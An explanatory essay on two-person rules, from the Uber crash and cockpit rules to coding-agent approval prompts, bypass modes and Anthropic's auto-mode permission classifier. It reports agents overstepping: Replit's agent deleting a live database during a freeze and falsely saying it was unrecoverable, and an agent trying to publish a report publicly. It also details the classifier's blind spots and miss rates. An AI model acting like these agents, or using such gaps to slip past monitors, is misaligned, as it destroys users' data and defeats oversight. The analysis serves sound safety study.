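| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
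| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was imminent and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, although operators routinely encountered them.

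Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. Whenever the software detected a need for hard braking, it first waited while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car slowed gradually instead of braking at that maximum to make the impact less severe.

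Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking because its radar might have interfered with the radar in Uber's own system. That left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash.

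Uber had designed the software to leave emergencies to the operator, but she was relying on it to drive. The NTSB calls her lapse a typical effect of "automation complacency", and cites research showing that people monitor a system less well when it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Confirmation prompts have much the same problem when few of them warn of a real mistake.

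It is unclear whether a second operator would have saved Herzberg. The tagger's main job was to watch a laptop, so a tagger might not have seen her either. But it is hard to imagine the driver watching television throughout a shift with a colleague in the next seat. The NTSB makes a similar point when it describes the second operator as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities as well as another pair of eyes. The tablet took over the tagging, which was the part of the job that Uber had written down, but the driver no longer had a colleague there to see what they were doing.

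Uber did have a camera pointed at the driver, which could have partly replaced the witness. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. (The 18 cases span the months before and after the change, so they can't show whether operators used their phones more once they were alone.)

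The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. It concluded that removing the second person had made the poor oversight more harmful.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. It put a second person back in every car, with explicit instructions to watch the road too. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber changed its own radar frequency to prevent interference and turned Volvo's emergency braking back on. It also removed the one-second delay.

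Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, at least at 25 miles per hour. In its simulation of the crash, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. That suggests better software could have prevented her death without a second operator, but Uber removed the second operator in 2017, before it had that software. In December 2020 it agreed to sell the self-driving division, so there was little time to see whether the restored two-person rule would have lasted.

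### The second person in the cockpit

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US airlines had to install reinforced cockpit doors by April 2003 (Lo Nostro, 2026, *Key aircraft incidents that reshaped aviation safety rules since 9/11*). Such doors can also keep out the captain. On March 24, 2015, Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, locked himself in the cockpit alone and flew the plane into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

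Three days later EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, issued a temporary recommendation that airlines keep two authorized people in the cockpit at all times or find an equivalent safeguard (*Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment*, 2015). In practice, a flight attendant usually came into the cockpit when a pilot went to the toilet.

Many pilots disliked the measure. The European Cockpit Association (ECA, 2016) objected that it was not based on a structured risk assessment. EASA had meanwhile opened a public survey, and individual pilots sent in 86% of the nearly 3,800 responses. To keep pilots from dominating the results, EASA also analyzed a weighted sample of 268 responses. In that sample, 165 respondents did not think the measure effective and appropriate, 81 did, and 22 had no opinion, according to EASA's *Summary of survey results on “Assessment of effectiveness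 of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation”* (2016). The added risk respondents named most often was to security. They also mentioned distraction, and more work and stress for cabin crew.

EASA warned that the responses might not be representative. Only nine of the 268 came from outside the airlines, authorities, industry associations and flight crews, so the responses included almost no views from the passengers the rule protected.

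In July 2016 EASA replaced the recommendation with advice that each airline assess the risks and decide for itself. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (Claros, 2016) describes a practical difficulty with the rule: only some aircraft have an easily accessible spare seat in the cockpit. In April 2017 the German airlines announced plans to drop the rule by June 1. Swiss was abandoning it as well, according to The Local's *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash* (2017).

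The German airlines opposed the rule on safety grounds. Their association objected to the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door" (Associated Press, 2017) because an attacker could wait for it. DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) reports that the association counted 1,074 hijackings since 1931 and only four pilot suicides. A flight attendant in the cockpit also couldn't help passengers in an emergency. The airlines promised more mental health checks and psychological support for pilots in place of the rule.

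The objection about the door is reasonable, but the count of hijackings is weak support for it. Many of those hijackings happened before airlines had reinforced doors, and a typical hijacking kills far fewer people than a deliberate crash. The door also has to open when a pilot goes to the toilet, whether or not a flight attendant takes the empty place. The relevant comparison is between the attacks that the extra opening and closing would make possible and the disasters that the second person would prevent, which can't be worked out from a total going back to 1931.

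The airlines could reasonably doubt that a flight attendant would stop a determined pilot. In 2026 a flydubai co-pilot stabbed his captain with an emergency axe. Prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates called it a terrorist attack. The plane fell 16,000 feet before passengers and a stand-by crew helped bring it under control, and the injured captain landed it safely, Lo Nostro reports.

A less dramatic event did more to revive the rule. In February 2024, a Lufthansa co-pilot fainted on a flight to Seville while the captain was in the lavatory. The plane continued on autopilot with 205 people on board while the co-pilot unintentionally operated some of the controls (Stambaugh, *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted*, 2025). The captain eventually got back into the cockpit and diverted to Madrid. Lufthansa had once required a crew member to enter the cockpit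 when a pilot left (AirlineGeeks, *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision*, 2025). Spanish investigators recommended that EASA tell airlines to reassess their procedures, The Express Tribune reported.

EASA restored its recommendation on May 18, 2026. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the two-person policy is mandatory, and at European airlines that had kept it voluntarily. EASA concluded from this that the policy had not introduced risks greater than that of locking a pilot out. It now wants airlines to give the second person specific duties, such as operating the door, keeping the other pilot free from distraction and raising the alarm, and to keep the door open as briefly as possible.

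The main argument for the rule had changed from preventing pilot suicide to responding to pilot illness. A flight attendant may not be able to overpower a pilot, but can call for help and open the door for the captain. The German airlines left out this benefit when they compared hijackings with suicides, even though EASA's list of incidents with one pilot in the cockpit starts in 2012, three years before the Germanwings crash.

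The recommendation still isn't binding. An airline can do without the second person if it shows its national authority that it has an equally safe alternative, and the recommendation doesn't cover planes whose cockpits have seats only for the pilots.

### Rules made after a failure

Edward Snowden had unusually wide access to the files of the US National Security Agency (NSA) because he worked for it as a contract system administrator. In June 2013, after he had passed thousands of those files to journalists, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the NSA would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators, so that no administrator could copy sensitive data unobserved.

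The rule remained in place, but the NSA did not fully follow it. In a public report in 2018, the agency's inspector general found that it had not properly implemented two-person controls on access to its data centers and equipment rooms, even though Edward Snowden's leaks five years earlier had given it strong reason to do so. The finding concerned access to rooms, so it doesn't establish how often administrators worked alone on the computers.

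Hawaii's emergency agency also acted quickly after its false missile alert of January 2018. It began requiring two people for both drills and real alerts, and it prepared a cancellation message because it had taken 38 minutes to send a correction. A second person would very likely have helped, since federal investigators found that other officers on duty had understood that they were in a drill.

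The rule could delay the alert in a real attack, when residents might have as little as 12 minutes to find shelter. If the second person is already in the room, the delay should last only seconds. It is unclear whether Hawaii still follows the rule, and because real missile alerts are rare, a lapse could go unnoticed for years.

### Nuclear weapons

The American two-person rule for nuclear weapons has lasted since about 1960. The Defense Department's definition requires at least two authorized people to be present, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures". Both need this ability because a guard who doesn't understand the work could watch a colleague sabotage a weapon without realizing it.

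In the underground launch centers for Minuteman missiles, equipment enforces part of the two-person rule. Two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a crew in another launch center must also send the command. Officers who find these steps tedious can't turn them off in a setting.

Launch officers have been less reliable than the switches. In 2013 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had twice disciplined officers that year for leaving the blast door of a launch center open while one of the two slept. Officers were allowed to take turns sleeping during a 24-hour shift, but only with the door shut. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of launch officers had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating, so a second officer was not always a reliable check on the first.

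The rule binds the people who handle nuclear weapons and carry out a launch order, but the president can give that order without anyone else's agreement. Presidents have kept that authority largely because a second approver could cause a fatal delay during an attack, an objection that also applies to Hawaii's rule.

### Code review

Many companies apply a two-person rule to software, requiring a second programmer to read and approve a change before it goes live. GitHub, the most widely used site for storing code, can enforce this by blocking changes from being merged without an approval. But by default the restriction doesn't apply to a project's administrators, who can merge their own changes without approval unless someone removes the exemption.

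The friction in code review is mostly waiting for the reviewer. Google requires review for nearly every change, and its researchers reported in 2018, when people wrote the code, that the median review took less than four hours. A coding agent can produce a change in minutes, so review soon becomes the slowest part of the process.

Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, used data from more than 10,000 developers to compare teams by how much they used AI. In 2025 it reported that teams with high use merged 98% more changes and spent 91% longer on reviews. The comparison can't prove that AI caused the difference, but nearly twice as many changes very likely created extra work for reviewers.

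Some teams have responded by dropping the requirement. In February 2026 OpenAI described an internal product for which its coding agent, Codex, had written all the code, about a million lines. People could review changes but didn't have to, and agents did almost all the reviewing. The team argued that when agents work so much faster than people can read, it is better to correct mistakes later than to wait for review. StrongDM, a security company, went further that month and published a rule that humans must not review the code. It relied on automated tests, some of which it hid from the agents that wrote the code.

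OpenAI's argument applies Alan Cooper's case for undo to a whole program, and it has the same limit. Correcting the code doesn't restore customer data that a bad change deleted.

Amazon, by contrast, added a two-person rule after an outage. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes that led to a 13-hour interruption of one of the company's cloud services in December. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not. Amazon blamed the engineer's overly broad permissions, not the AI, but it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

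Companies have also taken a middle position, adding AI reviewers but still requiring human approval. In 2025, according to GitHub's documentation, a review by Copilot, its AI assistant, did not count toward the required approvals. A reviewing tool that Anthropic released in March 2026 also left approval to a person. After Anthropic began using the tool on its own code, the share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as wrong, so the human reviewers had probably been missing a good deal, though some of the changes that had passed without comment were no doubt fine.

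An AI reviewer can check the fortieth change of the day as carefully as the first, but its independence is doubtful, especially if the same model wrote the code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two AI reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous changes, they may therefore both miss well over 4% of them, the share expected if their errors were independent. The permission classifiers that approve agents' actions have the same problem.

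A human who approves code after an AI has reviewed it may not be independent either. If the reviewer sees that the tool found no problems and approves the change without reading it, the record will still show two reviews.

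## Coding agents: how approval prompts were worked around

While it works, a coding agent can delete files, read passwords or alter a live database, and a reviewer may see no trace of this in the finished code. Approval prompts were the original check on these actions. Many programmers disliked them, and by the summer of 2026 a large share had reduced or eliminated the prompts they saw, mostly with settings that the vendors provided.

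### Why agents asked so often

When a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, a language model proposes a step, such as opening a file. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the step and returns the result, and the model proposes another. Many steps are shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. These normally run with the programmer's own permissions, so an agent that can clear out a temporary folder can usually delete the programmer's documents too.

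*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes coding-agent sessions with hundreds of steps. If 200 steps need approval and each prompt takes ten seconds to read and answer, the programmer spends about 33 minutes on prompts. The agent also has to wait at the next prompt whenever the programmer is away.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but concedes that it stopped people from starting a large task and walking away. OpenAI's Codex was just as strict when it came out in April 2025. Its default mode, "Suggest", let the agent read files but required approval for all file changes and all other shell commands, according to OpenAI's original instructions. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was looser about files. Its security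 guide says the agent can change most project files without asking, and advises users to keep old versions so that they can undo its edits. Terminal commands, which are harder to undo, needed approval by default.

### Requests for fewer prompts

On December 4, 2024, huangyingw (2024) asked on Cursor's forum for an option to accept and run everything automatically. The user was repeatedly updating a server, found the loop of approvals painful, and wrote, "I would take the risk myself." A Cursor employee replied on December 16 that the company was looking into it. The next day, Cursor (2024) released "Yolo Mode" (short for "you only live once"), which ran terminal commands without asking. Cursor must already have been working on the mode, so this request can't have been the cause, but it shows what users wanted.

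The new mode still blocked destructive commands by default, and people complained about the prompts that remained. In an early 2025 thread titled *Cursor is ALWAYS asking confirmation to run terminal commands!*, a user said they still got prompts for harmless commands, such as creating a folder, after turning the mode on and listing every command the agent might need. That October, another user asked how to allow "everything" and added, "Pls no lecture on security".

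In July 2025 Cursor tightened one part of the system by replacing its list of forbidden commands with a list of permitted ones, as AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls* reported. A list of forbidden commands is always incomplete, because many different commands can delete a file, whereas a gap in a list of permitted commands only gives the user an extra prompt. But Cursor kept a mode called "Run Everything", which checks nothing, even though it told users in its own security guide never to use it.

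Other vendors provided similar modes. Claude Code had the startup option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Codex had "Full Access". Google's Gemini CLI, released in June 2025, had a YOLO mode. GitHub Copilot's agent gained an experimental setting that year that automatically approved all its actions.

Once one product had a bypass mode, users of other products could point to it. In February 2026 a user of Antigravity, Google's code editor, posted *[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode* (2026), which cited Claude Code's option as the model to follow. The user had already chosen "Turbo" and "Always Proceed" but still saw confirmations. Some Antigravity users had installed third-party extensions that accepted the prompts for them, although Windows Vista's secure desktop had been designed to stop one program from answering another's prompts.

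OpenAI tried to reduce the need for prompts, as Microsoft had wanted Windows developers to do. By 2026 Codex normally worked inside a sandbox that limited it to the project's files and cut off the internet, and it asked for approval only when it needed to go beyond those limits. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval.

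Prompts on 720 of 10,000 actions were apparently still too many. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the restrictions frustrated users and made long background tasks nearly impossible. To avoid the prompts, some users switched to Full Access, which also removed the sandbox's protection from all 10,000 actions.

In the spring of 2026, all three companies introduced permission classifiers as an alternative to prompts and bypass modes. Cursor's *Run Modes* records that the company then deprecated "Ask Every Time", the option to approve each action, on May 22, 2026. New users could get the same behavior only by choosing the mode based on permitted commands and leaving the list empty.

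Cursor also used its prompts to move people to the classifier. In *Run mode not respected*, a July 2026 complaint, a user describes a prompt with a box for the classifier already ticked. Anyone who approved the command without noticing the box changed the setting for all later work. In another forum thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a Cursor employee defended the design by saying that most people using the permitted list "simply click Run on every command". If so, many would also have accepted the new mode without reading about it. The employee may have been right that the change made them safer, but Cursor relied on the same inattention it wanted to protect them from to get them to accept it.

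### Why a rule for Python allows anything

A programmer who is tired of approving a command can click "don't ask again" or write a rule in a settings file. Some of these standing permissions are fairly narrow, but a rule that allows every `python` command is broad. The command runs any program written in the Python language, and that program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other commands. Because the agent can write the program itself, the rule in effect allows anything the agent might do.

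Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that allowed some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar tools, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule, and so almost half of all active users, had let the agent run practically any command. In the second case, about a quarter of active users had.

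People at AI companies also work around approval prompts, so inexperience doesn't explain the practice very well. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". One settings file gave Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with the protections off.

Coding agents encourage broad permission rules when they offer them just as a prompt has annoyed the user. Zhong and colleagues show a prompt from Codex after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. Codex had written a dense script to do this, and one option was to approve it and never be asked again about that type of edit. OpenCode, an open-source agent, offers narrower permissions. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven agents' source code, it uses a dictionary of about 130 commands to decide how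 much of a command to include in a standing permission. Approving a `git commit`, which saves a version of the code, therefore doesn't approve everything else that `git` can do. This helps with tools like `git`, but a rule about a command's name still can't limit what a program does once the command has started it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people choose better when they write their rules in advance, with nothing interrupting them. Participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, either approving actions one at a time or first writing rules for what the agent could do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the rule-writers mostly chose "ask", which sent the decisions back to them as prompts. They then approved 66.8% of the prompts in which the agent was overstepping,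 compared with 40.3% among people who had written no rules. Perhaps they felt that they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison was exploratory and used only seven overstepping actions, so it is better evidence that advance rules can fail than of how much harm they do.

Developers can also write limits in plain language, in a file of instructions that the agent reads when it starts. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 such files, in which 14.8% had some content about security. A written instruction is weaker than a prompt because the model has to remember it and follow it. Zhong and colleagues collected 56 reports of agents that didn't follow their users' instructions. In 38 of these the model ignored the instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its working memory during a long session. (Some reports involved both.)

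### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August the rate was 97%. The other August figures have different denominators and are easy to mix up.

| Figure | What it is a share of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Permission prompts | Prompts that users approved |
| 49.5% | Active command-line users | Those with a hand-written rule allowing shell commands |
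| 62% | Users | Those who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command |
| 25% | Interactive sessions | Those that started in bypass mode |

Anthropic published the August figures to explain why it was making its classifier the default, so it had a reason to present manual approval as a failure. It interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people were clicking by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone can't show it. Standing permissions remove routine commands from the prompts, so the remaining commands should be riskier and the approval rate should fall. Instead it rose from 93%, and the figures don't show whether people were paying less attention or newer models were proposing fewer bad actions.

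The 62% also needs careful interpretation, since it includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command and people who always use bypass mode. The 25% is the most informative figure because those sessions began with almost all prompts turned off. Some of them presumably took place on isolated machines with nothing valuable to lose, though, where Anthropic recommended using bypass mode.

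(Bypass mode has since become slightly less absolute. Anthropic's current guide lists a few actions that Claude Code won't approve automatically in any mode, including the deletion of critical folders. Users can turn off the prompt for dangerous deletions in bypass mode.)

### Rejecting a plan and rejecting a command

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it changes any code. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic takes the gap as evidence that people scrutinize plans more. This is plausible, because a plan appears once, in ordinary language, and describes something the user cares about, while a prompt shows one command out of dozens.

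But much of the gap may arise because users have to choose the same button, "No, keep planning", to reject a plan or to ask for changes. A programmer who only wants a different name for one file therefore counts as rejecting the plan.

A plan also contains many steps. If users would object to 3% of steps, whether shown in a plan or a prompt, and the steps are independent, a 16-step plan would contain at least one objectionable step about 39% of the time. Users could therefore produce Anthropic's figures without reading plans more carefully than prompts.

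There is also some selection, since people who ask for a plan have chosen to review one, whereas prompts interrupt everyone. And when a prompt follows an approved plan, the user has already agreed to the general idea and has less reason to refuse.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. This would also make the rejection rates easier to interpret. Testing which check catches more danger would require planting the same dangerous step in both. Reviewing plans would certainly miss some accidents. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that wiped an entire drive because a command had faulty quotation marks, an error that would not have appeared in any plan.

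### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how people's habits changed as they used Claude Code more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

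Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Part of the increase in interruptions may have a simpler explanation, which is that users who don't see a prompt they could refuse have to interrupt the agent to stop it.

The reasons for interrupting also suggest that users mostly do it to steer the agent rather than to prevent harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting works well when an agent is spending ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it is little use against a command that deletes a database in a second.

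Irreversible commands seem to be rare. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That figure depends on Claude's judgment and covers many kinds of agent besides Claude Code, but it suggests that checks could be focused on a small fraction of actions.

### Careful reviewers of code who wave commands through

Independent surveys support the general picture, though they rely on people to report their own diligence accurately. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected services, at 36%.

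Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often casually approved at least one type of action, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed between two versions of the code, approved several risky types of action less casually, but this may be because they are more careful people.

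Among developers aware of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval could itself cause incidents that make developers aware of such problems, so the difference doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

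Salerno and colleagues got more favorable answers when they asked 107 practitioners about permissions. Among them, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant approval defeated the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Yet 76.6% said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% said they would never grant full administrator rights. If they behave as they describe, many users save their attention for the prompts that seem riskiest, which can work when the prompt makes the danger obvious.

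### Three losses of data

Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Automatically approved actions contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that didn't tell the user enough contributed to 31. Most of the reports involved neither, because the agent often already had permission to do the damage. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved some permanent loss. Dramatic accidents are more likely to be reported publicly, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often agents destroy files.

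In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service that builds apps from conversations with an agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin recovered it himself. As far as his account shows, no approval prompt appeared before the deletion. His requirement for permission existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the software did not enforce it. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones so that an agent's experiments could no longer reach customers' data.

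In another case from Zhong and colleagues' collection, a user turned off the setting that stops Cursor's agent from deleting files automatically, so that the agent could clear out some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Turning off the protection made sense for the original task, but the permission stayed in place after the task was over, as standing permissions generally do.

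The third loss is harder to blame on a missing prompt. In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent proposed cleaning up with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud systems from a written description. The description also covered the live course site, so the cleanup command destroyed that site's database, which held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon restored the database about a day later.

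Grigorev wrote that the proposal had looked logical and that he had not stopped it. It is unclear whether Claude Code displayed an approval prompt, but he had seen what the agent intended and let it continue, so he would probably have approved a prompt showing the same command. In Norman's terms this was a mistake, not a slip. Grigorev needed to know that the command would delete the course database, which was not clear from the command itself. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he reviews and carries out any destructive action himself.

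## Letting a classifier approve in the user's place

In March 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Code an "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether the agent's actions may run. The company intended it mainly for people who had already turned off their approval prompts. By the end of September it was the default for nearly everyone, including people who had kept the prompts.

### Which actions the classifier sees

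Claude Code sends only some actions to the classifier. According to Anthropic, reading and searching files needs no review because it can't change anything. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, since the programmer can inspect and reverse them through version control. The classifier reviews the rest: shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and requests to start subagents (helpers that take on part of the task).

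The user's standing permissions still apply, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run anything, such as one allowing every `python` command. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, stay in force. A user who had given up most of their protection with a Python rule therefore gets some of it back.

Anthropic has since tightened the exemptions. According to Anthropic's current guide, changes to sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project. Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent tries to read something outside the project's folders. It also asks before the agent deletes a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. In a terminal, if the user doesn't respond within two minutes, Claude Code blocks the deletion and the agent carries on with something else.

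### A quick filter and a slower review

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It left out tool output mainly to guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page the agent will read. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was also worse at spotting overreach when it saw this material.

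The classifier may lack a fact it needs. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it.

A quick filter first checks each action. It outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and can reverse the decision. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower review adds cost and delay to only a few.

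The built-in rules cover actions such as sending secrets to outsiders, deploying to live systems and overwriting a shared project's history. The classifier judges what an action would do, however the agent words it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier checks the script's contents, which a rule based on the command's name can't do.

Users can authorize many of these actions, but they have to be specific. Under Anthropic's current rules, "you can force-push" doesn't permit the agent to overwrite a branch that the user hasn't named. The rules also block `terraform destroy`, the kind of command that deleted Alexey Grigorev's course database. He would have had to approve the destruction explicitly instead of letting it continue. That might have made him notice what the command would delete, or he might have approved it anyway.

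Sending code or secrets to an outside destination triggers a hard denial, which nothing the user says can lift. To do it anyway, the user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own hard denials, but their ordinary block rules are weaker. Anthropic's configuration guide warns that a developer's personal "allow" entry can override an organization's soft block. For an absolute ban, the company needs a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before it runs the classifier.

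### After a block

When the classifier blocks something, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. In an example Anthropic gives from its own offices, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

After the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking a person. If the person approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either limit. If nobody is there to ask during an unattended run, the agent now keeps working without the blocked action, whereas in March Claude Code ended the run.

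A false alarm therefore usually costs one retry. A miss can cost much more because the dangerous action goes ahead.

### The March results

Anthropic measured the quick filter alone and then both stages together.

| Test | What it measures | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
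| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In a session with 200 actions, the filter alone would raise about 17 false alarms, and the two stages together would raise about one. However, the two stages together miss more dangerous actions than the filter alone.

The 17% miss rate is nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so it is presumably an average over several runs. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterward. They exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

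In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, the user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't mention overwriting the branch's history. Anthropic had tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good.

If one action in 2,000 is dangerous, the classifier will on average block almost ten safe actions for every dangerous one, so about nine in ten blocks will be false alarms. People who met that many false alarms would soon stop paying attention. Repeated false alarms don't make a classifier less accurate, and the agent deals with most of them.

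An independent test in April gave much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests that had a clear purpose but left some doubt about the target, scale or risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those it should have stopped. More than a third of the 253 were edits inside the project, which bypass the classifier. Among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so it was about as likely to block an acceptable action as a bad one.

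Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests and don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. So the 81% is a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, but it points to the same weakness Anthropic had found in deciding how much a vague request authorizes.

### One dangerous prompt and 1,053 testers

Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. Its case for changing the default therefore depended on how carefully people reviewed actions. To establish that, it needed to measure how often users caught actions they should have rejected, because a 97% approval rate doesn't show how careful they were.

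Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study, and had them work in an environment set up for it. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, to see whether the tester would approve it. The classifier judged the same commands.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, which is enough to work out the rest:

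| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Claude Code had required both the classifier and the tester to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Users would have had to put up with all the prompts again for six extra catches.

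The gain is small partly because the classifier and the testers tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the ones it allowed. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16, rather than 6, of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. The three approvers at Citibank had the same problem.

### How much the test proves

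Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits the research on habituation. But even early in a session, they missed about five in six dangerous commands, so repetition within the session can't explain most of the failure.

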